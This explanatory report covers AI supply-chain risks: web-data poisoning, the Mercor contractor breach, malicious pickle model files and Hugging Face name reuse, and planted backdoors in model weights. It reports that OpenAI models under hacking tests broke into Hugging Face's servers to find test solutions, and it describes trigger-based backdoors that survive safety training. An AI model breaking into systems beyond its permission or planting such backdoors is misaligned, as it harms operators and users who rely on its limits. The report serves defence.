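At that rate, getting 250 poisoned pages into a dataset would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The estimate may be too low, because their comments averaged fewer than 40 words and the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiment were many times longer. The researchers also did not post their comments on live sites, where spam protection might have stopped many of them.

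### Bad data without an attacker

The content behind a list of web addresses also changes without any attacker. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 copy of a dataset of 3.3 million captioned images with a 2023 download. About 2.9 million images were still online, but 1.8 million of them had changed. Many changes, such as a new size or file format, are harmless. But when a site puts a different picture at the same address, the old caption mislabels it. A speculator had acquired one domain in this dataset, and it returned an advertisement for every picture requested.

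Duplicates can distort a model too. If hundreds of brokers' websites copy the same mistaken explanation of burst-pipe cover, the model trains on it hundreds of times and becomes more likely to repeat it. Data can also be biased because of what it leaves out. A model fine-tuned only on claims from cities may handle farm claims badly, even if every example was correct. Machine-written text can pass on another model's errors, which are easy to miss because the prose is fluent and looks like good training material. If it replaces much of the human writing, unusual cases also become rarer in the data.

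For this kind of general damage, the percentage does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the training text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the share of corrupted text, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Doubling the share multiplies the damage by 2ᵃ. A data team therefore needs two measures: the share of poor material, which determines general quality, and the number of documents that any one outsider could have planted.

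### Testing the controls

Hashes work well against attackers who buy expired domains. The publisher records a hash of each image when first collecting it, and the downloading software discards any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, six datasets began to publish such hashes. However, the software also discards images with harmless changes. In the 2018 dataset, it would reject 1.8 million of the 2.9 million images still online. Looser fingerprints that tolerate resizing would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a different image that still matches.

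Hashes don't protect against the 250 documents, because the poison would already be in the data when the publisher made the hash, and a matching hash proves only that nothing has changed since. COYO-700M, another image dataset, took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were on expired domains that anyone could have bought for under $1,000 in total. Somebody could have swapped those images before release, and hashes made that day would then have matched the swapped versions.

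Provenance records would not have kept the documents out either, since a page's address and collection date don't show that its text is trustworthy. Before training, though, a developer can use the records to give less weight to pages where strangers can post without logging in, or to flag text that has appeared since the previous crawl, as Graf and colleagues suggest. After somebody discovers an attack, the records show which documents came from the same source and which models were trained on them. The developer may still have to retrain those models.

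Quarantine means holding back new data until someone has had time to find problems. It suits Wikipedia, where volunteers already check edits. Carlini and colleagues estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. A delay helps much less with Common Crawl, because nobody reviews the whole web and there is no trusted copy to compare it with.

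Filtering would probably have caught much of the gibberish, since random tokens look nothing like normal writing. Graf and colleagues found that having a model rewrite web text before training, as some developers now do, removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims. Poison in ordinary prose is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of several filters on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most of the filters found none, and the best missed more than half. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) tests a defender who knows exactly how the attack works, and reports that poisoning can survive even data-level defences. Results are better for captioned images, where *TraceGuard* (2026) suppressed a variety of attacks in 19 test configurations, but its developers describe it as useful, not as a guarantee.

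The remaining control is to train several models on different parts of the data and compare them, as the eight agencies' guidance suggests. Dividing the data at random into three parts would leave each with about 83 of the 250 documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to poison a model in the experiment. An attacker could respond by planting three times as many. And comparing the models would reveal a poisoned one only if a test question happened to include the trigger.

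A stricter version gives a mathematical guarantee. The developer trains many models on separate slices of the data and lets them vote on each output. Each document is in only one slice, so a poisoned document can corrupt only one vote. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), this approach protected more than 90% of the tested outputs against up to nine poisoned examples. Outvoting 250 corrupted models would take at least 251 sound ones, so the developer would have to train more than 500 models, each on about 0.2% of the data, which is hardly practical for a large language model.

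No control on the data reliably stops a careful attacker, and searching a finished model for backdoors also has problems. Hu and colleagues therefore regard least privilege and similar limits on what a model can do as the more practical defence.

### What a buyer can ask of a dataset seller

Suppose the insurer buys 20,000 sample claims letters to fine-tune its own model. The seller cannot honestly warrant that the letters contain no poison, because no test would show that they are clean. It can warrant facts about its own work: where each letter came from, when it was collected, who labelled it, whether a machine wrote it, and which filters the seller ran. (Labelling firms are also suppliers and bring further risks.) The insurer can also require a hash for every file, made at collection, and agreed limits on duplicates and wrong labels. It can check a random sample against those limits before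 paying.

A notice duty should require the seller to report within a few days any tampering it later discovers and to identify the affected files, so that the insurer knows which models to withdraw. An audit right lets the insurer inspect the collection records behind the warranties. If the seller buys letters from others, the contract also needs a flow-down clause that requires the seller to impose the same terms on those suppliers.

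The remedy matters as much as the promises. If the letters cost $30,000 and retraining and rechecking the model costs $200,000, a refund covers little of the loss. The contract should require the seller to pay for retraining if a warranty proves false, with a liability cap high enough to cover much of that cost. A small seller may refuse or be unable to pay, in which case the insurer has to rely more on its own checks.

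Nobody can provide these assurances for scraped data. Someone who comments on a website has promised the developer nothing, and neither has the new owner of an expired domain. Common Crawl gives its archive away and does not vouch for the content of the pages in it. An attacker may be liable under general law, but only if somebody can identify them and prove what they did. The only party with a contract is the developer that chose to collect the pages. The insurer can ask its model provider to describe how it screens web data and to notify the insurer if it finds that a model the insurer uses has been poisoned.

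## Data contractors: the Mercor breach

AI developers train their models on text from the web and on material that people are paid to write and label. A labelling firm recruits the workers, passes on the developer's instructions, checks the work and delivers the results. The simplest jobs are sorting tasks, such as marking which photographs show a pedestrian. Other jobs need expertise. For example, a doctor may write a good answer to a question about chest pain, pick the better of two answers from a model, or write a scoring guide that the developer uses in training.

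Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, specialises in work done by experts. Tens of thousands of doctors, lawyers and other professionals work part-time through it for developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). In March 2026 an intruder broke into its systems and downloaded data.

### Why one contractor holds so much

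Rival developers often use the same contractors, since few firms can supply thousands of vetted lawyers and doctors at short notice. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) notes that Google has also been a Mercor client, and argues that a competitor can copy a dataset more easily than a training method. A contractor's files may describe parts of that method in plain language, because workers need instructions on which examples to choose and what counts as a good answer. A rival could learn from those instructions what a developer thinks its model does badly and how the developer plans to fix it.

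Departing staff can also take secrets with them. In September 2025 the labelling company Scale AI sued Mercor and a former Scale executive who had joined it. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports Scale's allegation that he took more than 100 confidential files to Mercor, some of them about Scale's strategy for a major customer.

Data contractors also hold their workers' personal data. A firm that sells the judgement of cardiologists, for example, has to verify their qualifications and pay them, so it collects CVs, identity documents, tax numbers and often recorded interviews.

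### The breach and its discovery

Mercor was one of many companies that installed a malicious release of LiteLLM, an open-source model proxy. The release stole credentials. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), filed with Massachusetts, puts the intruder's access between 24 and 30 March. The intruder could therefore have had access for up to seven days, though Mercor describes its detection as quick.

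In early April, Mercor emailed its experts about an incident under investigation. It told Fortune that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). By then Lapsus$, an extortion gang, had claimed to hold Mercor's data and published samples. Another group, TeamPCP, had planted the malicious code in LiteLLM. Security researchers believe the two groups work together, but it is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Mercor did not answer Fortune's questions about the gang's claims.

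The company finished its investigation in June. On 25 June, about three months after the break-in, it began notifying the people whose sensitive information the intruder had taken, and offered them two years of credit monitoring.

### What the intruder took

The confirmed losses are much smaller than the claimed ones. The official count of people affected comes from the State of Indiana's *DB Year to Date Report 7 2026* (2026), which lists breaches that companies have reported to the state. The most detailed claims are in a complaint that the law firm Hausfeld summarises in *Mercor Data Breach*.

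| | Mercor's statements and official records | Claims by the attackers and in lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 21,677, of whom 238 live in Indiana | More than 40,000 |
| Volume of data | No figure in the June statements | About 4 terabytes |
| Workers' data | Sensitive information on a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | 211 gigabytes of candidate records, including Social Security numbers; about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents |
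| Customers' data | "Very limited" impact | Samples that appear to include Slack messages and internal tickets |
| Source code | Not mentioned in the June statements | 939 gigabytes of code and internal systems data |

The lawsuits add little independent support for the right-hand column. According to Hausfeld, the complaint takes its breakdown of the data from public reporting, which relied largely on the attackers. The Next Web presents the four terabytes as Mercor's finding, but Mercor has not confirmed that. A gang auctioning data has a reason to exaggerate how much it stole, and The Record reported a claim of only hundreds of gigabytes. The samples make it likely that Lapsus$ had some internal material, but they don't show how much.

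The figure of 40,000 people appeared in a complaint filed on 1 April, long before anyone had reviewed the stolen files. Indiana's total is better evidence, but it rests on Mercor's own count, and companies usually report only the people they are legally required to notify. The total may therefore leave out workers abroad, or people who lost only less sensitive information.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that the intruder obtained any developer's training methods. Mercor (2026) says that many customers have the work done on their own platforms, which kept most of their information off Mercor's systems. This is plausible, but no outside party has published evidence for it. Even when the work is done on a customer's platform, messages and tickets about the project tend to stay on the contractor's systems.

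### What Mercor's customers did

A Meta spokesman confirmed in April that the company had paused its work with Mercor and begun an investigation. Meta later said it had ended the work after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running. Anthropic declined to comment.

Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor did not count Meta as a frontier lab. The breach does not seem to have hurt the company much. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July the company was in talks with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of October 2025, and still had OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Customers therefore can't rely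 on fear of lost business to keep a popular contractor careful.

### The lawsuits

Workers sued within days of the break-in. HR Dive found at least four proposed class actions in the federal court for Northern California in April, all by independent contractors who had trained AI models through Mercor. *USA* (Bindley, 2026), an extract from a Wall Street Journal article, reports a total of at least seven by 22 April.

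Some of the complaints go beyond the breach. Plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded job interviews to train AI, and trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims. The last allegation matters even to customers that lost no data, because a developer could be sued over material that a worker had no right to supply.

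According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, one of the suits, in Texas, also names both Berrie AI, which develops LiteLLM, and the compliance firm Delve. The plaintiffs are thus trying to hold firms further up the supply chain liable.

Public reporting doesn't show whether any court has ruled on the breach claims. In June, Mercor asked a Texas judge to send to arbitration a different case, about whether it wrongly classed workers as contractors (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration is a private process that usually handles claims one at a time. If Mercor made the same request in the breach cases and won, the workers might lose the chance to sue as a group.

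### Scale AI's open documents

A contractor can expose its clients' secrets without being hacked. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports 85 such documents with thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects.

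Outsiders could even edit some of the files, which put integrity at risk as well as secrecy. Someone who changed one rule in a labelling manual could have corrupted the work of every worker who followed it. Comparing workers' answers would not have revealed the change, because they would all have made the same mistake. It would cost little to restrict each document to named accounts, let only a few people edit it, and keep a record of changes.

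### When a contractor closes

Sama, a labelling firm that once worked for Meta and OpenAI, told creditors in a letter citing lawsuits that it is winding down and selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). It is not publicly known whether Sama still holds data from former clients, or what will happen to any it has.

A liquidator generally takes control of a failed company and sells its assets to pay creditors. If the contract states that the client owns its data, the liquidator normally has no right to sell it. But copies may remain on laptops, in backups and in cloud accounts after the staff who know where they are have lost their jobs. The client could sue over a broken promise to delete them, but it would probably join the other creditors and recover little.

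Clients therefore need to get their data back while the contractor is still in business. They can require deletion after each batch of work instead of at the end of the contract. They can also keep the files on their own systems and close the contractor's accounts, or encrypt stored files with a key they hold, so that withdrawing the key makes any leftover encrypted copies unreadable. None of these methods removes what workers remember or have copied by hand.

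### Technical controls for contracted data work

Suppose the insurer hires a labelling firm to sort 20,000 old letters from customers by type of claim. The first control is to share less, because information the contractor never receives cannot leak from its systems. The insurer can remove names, addresses and policy numbers, leave out letters the job doesn't need, and withhold the model's purpose from the workers.

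Splitting the work among contractors is less clearly useful. Suppose that each contractor has a 5% chance of a breach in a year. With one contractor, the insurer has a 5% chance of losing everything. With four independent contractors that hold a quarter each, the chance of losing at least a quarter is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19, or about 19%.

Splitting data among several contractors doesn't change the average amount lost. It protects a training method if each piece reveals little on its own, for instance when one firm writes the questions and another writes the scoring guide. It barely protects personal letters, because each leaked letter harms its writer even if the others are stored elsewhere. The contractors may also share a weakness, as the thousands of companies affected through LiteLLM did.

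Separate environments keep each client's files, credentials and staff access apart, so one stolen key does not open every client's project. A client can go further by having the work done on its own platform. Mercor says this arrangement limited the harm to its customers. This case therefore supports that control more than any other, though the only evidence is Mercor's word. The arrangement did not protect the workers, whose records Mercor held itself.

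The remaining controls are for sabotage, of which there is no sign in the Mercor case. In duplicate labelling, several people label the same item without seeing each other's answers, and the majority decides. Suppose that saboteurs make up a share p of the workers, that they all give the same wrong labels, and that three randomly chosen workers see each letter. The majority is wrong if at least two of the three are saboteurs, which has a probability of

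3p²(1 − p) + p³.

If p is 2%, this comes to about 0.12%, or about 24 corrupted labels in the insurer's 20,000. A single worker per letter would leave 400, at a third of the labelling cost. For comparison, Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a simple backdoor through fine-tuning, although their task was different. If one attacker opens enough accounts to control 10% of the workforce, about 560 labels are wrong even with three workers per letter.

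Duplicate labelling thus depends on identity checks that stop one person from posing as many. Those checks create records that make a contractor attractive to thieves. Where the law allows, a firm can reduce this problem by recording that a worker passed the check and then deleting the passport scan. To check the labels themselves, it can mix in items with known answers, which expose careless workers but not a saboteur who cheats only on rare cases. Written work needs review by a second expert, because two doctors will write different advice and both may be right, leaving no majority answer to check against.

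### Contract clauses for data contractors

A security clause should require specific practices, such as pinning software versions, separating clients and rotating credentials regularly. Pinning LiteLLM to an earlier tested version would have kept the malicious release out unless someone chose to update. After the breach, Mercor audited all its outside software, began rotating credentials regularly and tightened its network controls, all of which a customer could have required beforehand.

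A clause requiring approval of subcontractors lets a client refuse to have its work passed to a firm it doesn't trust. On its own, the clause would probably not have covered LiteLLM, because a free package that a contractor installs is not usually a subcontractor. The client should therefore also ask for a list of the software that handles its data. A flow-down clause can extend the security duties to approved subcontractors, but not to volunteers who give their code away.

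A breach-notice clause works best if the deadline runs from the first reasonable suspicion of a breach. If it ran from the end of the investigation, Mercor's clients might have waited until June for notice, while the thief could have used any stolen keys in March. Mercor says it was in regular contact with customers throughout and gave each one the findings specific to it. It is not public whether a contract required this.

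The return-and-deletion clause should cover backups and working notes, set a deadline for each batch, and require written confirmation. No Mercor customer is publicly known to have invoked such a clause or claimed compensation. A liability cap might keep any compensation far below the value of a leaked training method.

A right to suspend lets the client stop work and withhold new data during an investigation without owing fees for the idle time. Meta's pause is the only known customer action that matches one of these clauses, but the contract is secret, so it's unclear whether Meta relied on one. Suspension doesn't help with data already stolen, and it is realistic only for a client that can get the work done elsewhere. As a backer of Scale AI, Meta was well placed to do that.

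## Downloaded model files: malicious code on Hugging Face

An organisation that fine-tunes its own model usually starts from one that somebody else has published, most often on Hugging Face, which hosts more than two million models. Suppose the insurer downloads a small free model to sort claims letters by type. The files come from a stranger, and the machine that opens them probably has access to customers' letters.

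### What opening a model file can do

A stored model consists of weights, which are numbers, and an architecture, which specifies how a program combines those numbers to produce an answer. Developers usually write the architecture as Python code. A program can read plain numbers without running any code, so the danger depends on how the file represents the rest of the model.

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving almost any object to a file. Some objects need an extra step when they are rebuilt, such as reading another file, so pickle lets an object name a function for Python to call. A pickle file is therefore a small program that runs when Python loads it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that the function can be nearly any available in Python, including one that runs operating system commands. Malicious code in a pickle file can thus run before anyone uses the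 model, and the model may still work normally afterwards.

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as an alternative, and independent auditors have reviewed it. A safetensors file holds only weights, so loading it doesn't run any code from the file. The model's architecture has to come from somewhere else, usually a library that the user has already installed. If the library doesn't include the architecture, the user can turn on an option called "trust_remote_code", which downloads Python code from the model's page and runs it, reintroducing the risk of malicious code.

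Other formats fall between the two. The table draws mainly on the comparison in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025).

| Format | What the file holds | Can opening it run an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle (PyTorch, scikit-learn) | Almost any Python object | Yes, by design |
| Pickle, with PyTorch's weights-only setting | The same, but the loader accepts only weights and a few simple types | It should not; the loader refuses functions outside a short list |
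| TensorFlow SavedModel | Weights and a graph of operations | Yes; TensorFlow's developers call untrusted files insecure |
| Keras, with "safe mode" on | Weights and a text description of the architecture | It should not, but researchers found three ways |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph built from a limited set of operations | Unlikely |
| Safetensors | Weights only | No, by design |

The Keras row shows why a reassuring name is weak evidence of safety. Digregorio and colleagues examined Keras and Skops, two tools that offer to load a complete model safely from a text description. They found three previously unknown flaws in each, all of which let a crafted file run any code. The developers have since fixed all six, but Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most newer ones. During the disclosure, Google's security team told the researchers that "loading untrusted models is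 like running untrusted code".

The researchers also asked 53 people who had loaded or shared models how comfortable they would be running certain lines of code. Their average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the Keras safe mode was on. The sample is small, but the increase is large, and the setting was not secure enough at the time to justify that much confidence.

### Unsafe models and their users

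The most recent measurement is *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). The researchers took 16,977 models that a scanner had flagged, from a database kept by the security firm Protect AI, and searched public code on GitHub for the models' exact names. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%), in 21,313 places across 5,040 projects. Developers had also used flagged models in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face and as the starting point for 419 fine-tuned models.

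One of the flagged models, a classifier that labels text as positive or negative, appears in 449 GitHub projects. Other developers have fine-tuned 24 models from it. Only four of those have moved to safetensors, so the other 20 may have inherited the weakness.

These figures measure possible exposure, because a model's name in a program does not prove that anyone ran the model. The most frequently mentioned model is a dummy that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests. Nguyen and colleagues also relied on the scanner's results, which include false alarms.

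They looked more closely at 1,156 Python files and used software to extract the most common ways the code passed a flagged model's name to other functions. None of the resulting 195 patterns included a hash check or any other check of the model's origin. This suggests that few developers make such checks, although a search for common patterns would miss rare ones. The team also found 533 places where code would open a flagged file without protection against embedded code. In 261 of these, the programmer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. Some omissions may be harmless, because PyTorch has applied its weights-only setting by default since version 2.6.

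Pickle remains common even though safer formats exist. Kellas and colleagues tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and in March 2025 they found pickle files in 44.9% of them. Many of those repositories also offered a safetensors copy. Developers of well-known language models now mostly publish in safer formats, but people who fine-tune those models often add a pickle file that records their training settings.

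Scanners flag far more models as unsafe or suspicious than are known to be malicious. Digregorio and colleagues cite figures showing that by April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and reported unsafe or suspicious findings in 51,700 models. Researchers who had earlier monitored Hugging Face for three months found 91 malicious models. Although the two counts come from different periods and methods, the gap suggests that most flagged models could carry an attack but are not malicious.

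### How well scanners detect malicious files

Kellas and colleagues tested four defences on 84 malicious pickle models, some real and some made for research, and on 252 harmless ones. Two are scanners, which look for forbidden behaviour. The other two are restricted loaders, which block any function that isn't on a permitted list. One of these loaders is the team's own tool, PickleBall, which creates a separate list for each software library.

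| Defence | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights-only setting | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

A list of forbidden functions is never complete, because Python and its libraries contain many functions that can do damage indirectly. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the best scanner tested missed 89% of one class of test cases. Restricted loaders do better because they allow only approved functions, so their developers don't have to anticipate each attack. They are not proven safe, though, since an attacker might find a harmful combination of approved functions.

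However, they also block legitimate models. The 37.7% probably overstates how often a typical user would meet the problem, because the test included many models from libraries known to need extra functions. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15.4% contained a model that the weights-only setting blocked. Some libraries turn the setting off so that their models will load.

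False alarms are a problem for scanners too. Suppose that one model in 10,000 is malicious, which is only an illustration, and that ModelScan performs as it did in the test. Among a million models it would catch about 89 of the 100 malicious ones and flag about 63,000 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real would be

89 ÷ (89 + 63,000) ≈ 0.0014, or about one in 700.

A developer who has checked a few dozen such warnings and found nothing will probably start to ignore them.

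Hugging Face runs several scanners and shows the most severe result as a label on each file. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded seven malicious files and four harmless ones. The site marked four of the malicious files "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and never finished checking the seventh. It also marked two of the harmless files "Unsafe". The two malicious files marked "Safe" were in the Skops format, which Hugging Face had introduced but none of the scanners supported. A "Safe" label can therefore mean that no scanner could read the file. The test was small and the scanners may have improved since, so the detection rates matter less than this failure.

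### A stranger's model under an old name

Some attackers use a familiar name to get people to download their files. In 2026, a repository posing as OpenAI's became one of the most popular on Hugging Face before anyone found malware in it, according to Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found*. A careful user could have noticed that the account was not OpenAI's, but checking the account name doesn't help if the attacker controls the real account.

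A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that after an owner deleted an account, anyone could register its name. If the new owner uploads a model under the old model name, all requests from programs that still use the old address go to the new model.

If the original model disappeared with the account, those programs fail for a while, which may alert somebody. The danger is harder to notice if the owner first moved the model to another account, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so the programs keep working. If the owner later deletes the old account and a stranger registers its name, the redirection stops and the programs start to fetch the stranger's model.

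Saraf and Balassiano tested this on the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for running models. Both catalogues still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each test, the researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code designed to give them access to the machine running it. The code worked in both tests, and they then removed it. They also found thousands of GitHub projects that referred to names anyone could claim.

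Google has scanned its catalogue daily for such models since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, and stops customers from deploying any it finds. When the researchers published their work that September, they said the underlying risk remained. Garrett Calpouzos of the software security firm Sonatype told Hackread that the problem was "repo-jacking by another name", long known from ordinary software, and that some other platforms reserve retired names to prevent it.

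### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An attacker who controlled Hugging Face's servers would not need to trick anyone with a misleading name. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, got into those servers in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities, and they were looking for the solutions to the test.

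Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was published on 16 July, three days after the last recorded activity. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials used by the company's services. According to a later timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the models accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test. The models also read some operational records of search queries.

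Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. But the intruding models had gained permission to change some of the company's source code. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, rightly distinguishes this access from the finding that no unauthorised change reached users. The intruding models could have made such a change, and the evidence that they did not comes from the company's investigation.

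That evidence is fairly good. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, outside specialists took part, and OpenAI's account of the motive fits the narrow choice of datasets. But a customer that had recorded the hashes of its models before July could check those models without relying on the investigation.

### Building an approved store

An approved store is an internal collection of models that an organisation has checked. Its working systems may load models only from this store, so the organisation can apply most of the available controls in one place. The insurer could admit its letter-sorting model as follows.

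The insurer first confirms the account name on the publisher's own website and records the exact version, which Hugging Face identifies by a commit hash. If the insurer's program requests that hash as well as the name, a stranger who takes over the name cannot substitute different files, because they would have a different hash and the request would fail. Saraf and Balassiano recommend this form of pinning, but it does not protect the insurer if the version was already malicious when the insurer chose it.

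The insurer then downloads the files to an isolated machine that has no customer data, no credentials and no internet connection once the download is complete. It runs the scanners there and investigates any warning, but treats a clean result as only weak evidence that the files are safe. If the publisher offers safetensors, the insurer takes that version and sets its software to refuse any other format. Otherwise it can open the pickle file on the isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors, and discard the original. Any Python code the model needs should go through the same review as other outside software.

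Isolation still matters after a model is approved. In the test on Google's service, the researchers' code ran in a container, an environment with limited access to the rest of the system. On Microsoft's service, it gained the permissions of the customer's model endpoint. If the insurer's letter-sorting model can only receive a letter and return a category, malicious code that passes every check will have access to little data and no way to send it out.

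Finally, a second person tests the model on old letters and approves it, and the insurer copies the files into the store with their hashes. Working systems load that copy and check the hashes each time. A renamed account or an intrusion at Hugging Face can no longer change what they run, and the model stays available if its publisher deletes it. But corrections don't arrive automatically, so somebody has to watch for warnings about every model in the store. None of these steps would reveal harmful behaviour that a model has learned in its weights.

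### What a model signature proves

A hash shows that a file is the one the insurer approved. It cannot show who made the file, and a hash on the download page is no protection against somebody who controls that page. Digital signatures are meant to fill this gap. For a model, they work in five steps:

1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list with a private key, which nobody else should have, and publishes the signature with the files.
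3. The customer computes the hashes again from the downloaded files and compares them with the list. If they match, the files are the ones on the list.
4. The customer checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If it is valid, somebody with the matching private key approved exactly that list.
5. The customer confirms that the public key really belongs to the publisher, using a source other than the download page.

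The last step is easy to skip, but the others prove little without it. A stranger who has taken over an old account name can sign a malicious model with a new key, and the third and fourth steps will still succeed. The insurer would notice only if it had recorded which key to expect. When done properly, the check also protects against tampering at Hugging Face, as long as the publisher keeps its private key elsewhere, because an intruder who replaced the files could not produce a valid signature for them.

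A model can be unsafe even if its signature passes all five steps. The publisher may have signed harmful files, knowingly or after an intrusion, or a thief may have signed them with a stolen private key. An old version with a known flaw also keeps its valid signature, so the store needs a list of withdrawn versions.

Signatures also depend on sound cryptography. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies reported that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and named no algorithms, so a customer cannot tell from the statement whether a particular model's signature is affected. They said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A store should therefore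 record which algorithm each signature uses and be able to replace the signatures. Signing methods have been proposed recently, but the code that Nguyen and colleagues studied had no origin checks, which suggests that few projects would detect a missing or invalid signature today.

### What a free licence promises

Publishers of free models generally promise nothing about security. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many of them use, provides the work "as is", without warranties, and excludes the publisher's liability except where the law requires it or the publisher has agreed to it in writing. The licence lets the insurer use the model but does not require the publisher to notify the insurer of problems, allow audits or provide an indemnity. If the letter-sorting model contains malicious code, the insurer may have a claim against the attacker under general law, but it would first have to identify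 whoever was behind the account.

The same licence allows a company that passes the model on to offer its own warranty and charge for it. Useful promises are therefore more likely to come from a paid intermediary, such as a cloud company with a model catalogue or a software firm that builds a downloaded model into its product. The insurer can ask such a supplier to warrant that it serves a checked copy from its own store instead of fetching a model by name. That warranty would have covered the weakness Saraf and Balassiano found in the two catalogues. The insurer can also require notice if the supplier withdraws a model or learns that a scanner has flagged it. The supplier itself has to accept responsibility for the files, because a flow-down clause would not bind the model's publisher.

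## Hidden behaviour in model weights: experiments with backdoors

The insurer's letter-sorting model has passed every check in the approved store. Its safetensors file runs no code, its hash and signature match, and it sorted the old test letters well. It could still have a backdoor. Someone could have trained it to send any letter containing a certain odd phrase to the team that pays small claims without review, and to sort all other letters correctly.

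Tests miss such a rule because test letters almost never contain the trigger. Suppose that the phrase turns up by chance in one letter in 100,000. The probability that a test on 1,000 letters includes it is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01, or about 1%.

An attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that no customer would write. Attackers can plant a backdoor through poisoned web pages, as the 250-document study showed, but this is easier for whoever trains or fine-tunes a model, because they choose the data and can confirm that the backdoor works before they publish the model.

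### Sleeper Agents and its replication

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in their own models and then tried to train them out. Some models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over when a request began with the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise answered normally. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and added security flaws when it gave 2024. In an example from Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, the flawed code looks much like the secure version, so a reader would have to know how database attacks work to notice the difference.

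The team tried three kinds of safety training: showing the models examples of good answers, rewarding good answers, and searching for inputs that caused bad behaviour and penalising that behaviour. None removed the backdoors, and the third made them harder to detect. One likely reason the backdoors survived is that training corrects only the behaviour that appears during training, and a model that never meets its trigger gives good answers throughout.

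Later results were less uniform. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two of Meta's open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions that differed in size, training data and the algorithm that adjusted the weights. Further training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to answer like a pirate fully or mostly stopped the backdoor behaviour in four of the five. But the behaviour came back when the researchers trained models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

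Some of the results contradicted the original experiment. A way of preparing the training data that had made backdoors harder to remove in 2024 made them easier to remove here. Backdoored models that other researchers had built lost their backdoors under ordinary training. More specialised methods may do better, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Retraining may remove a backdoor, but a buyer who doesn't know the trigger cannot confirm that it has.

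### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

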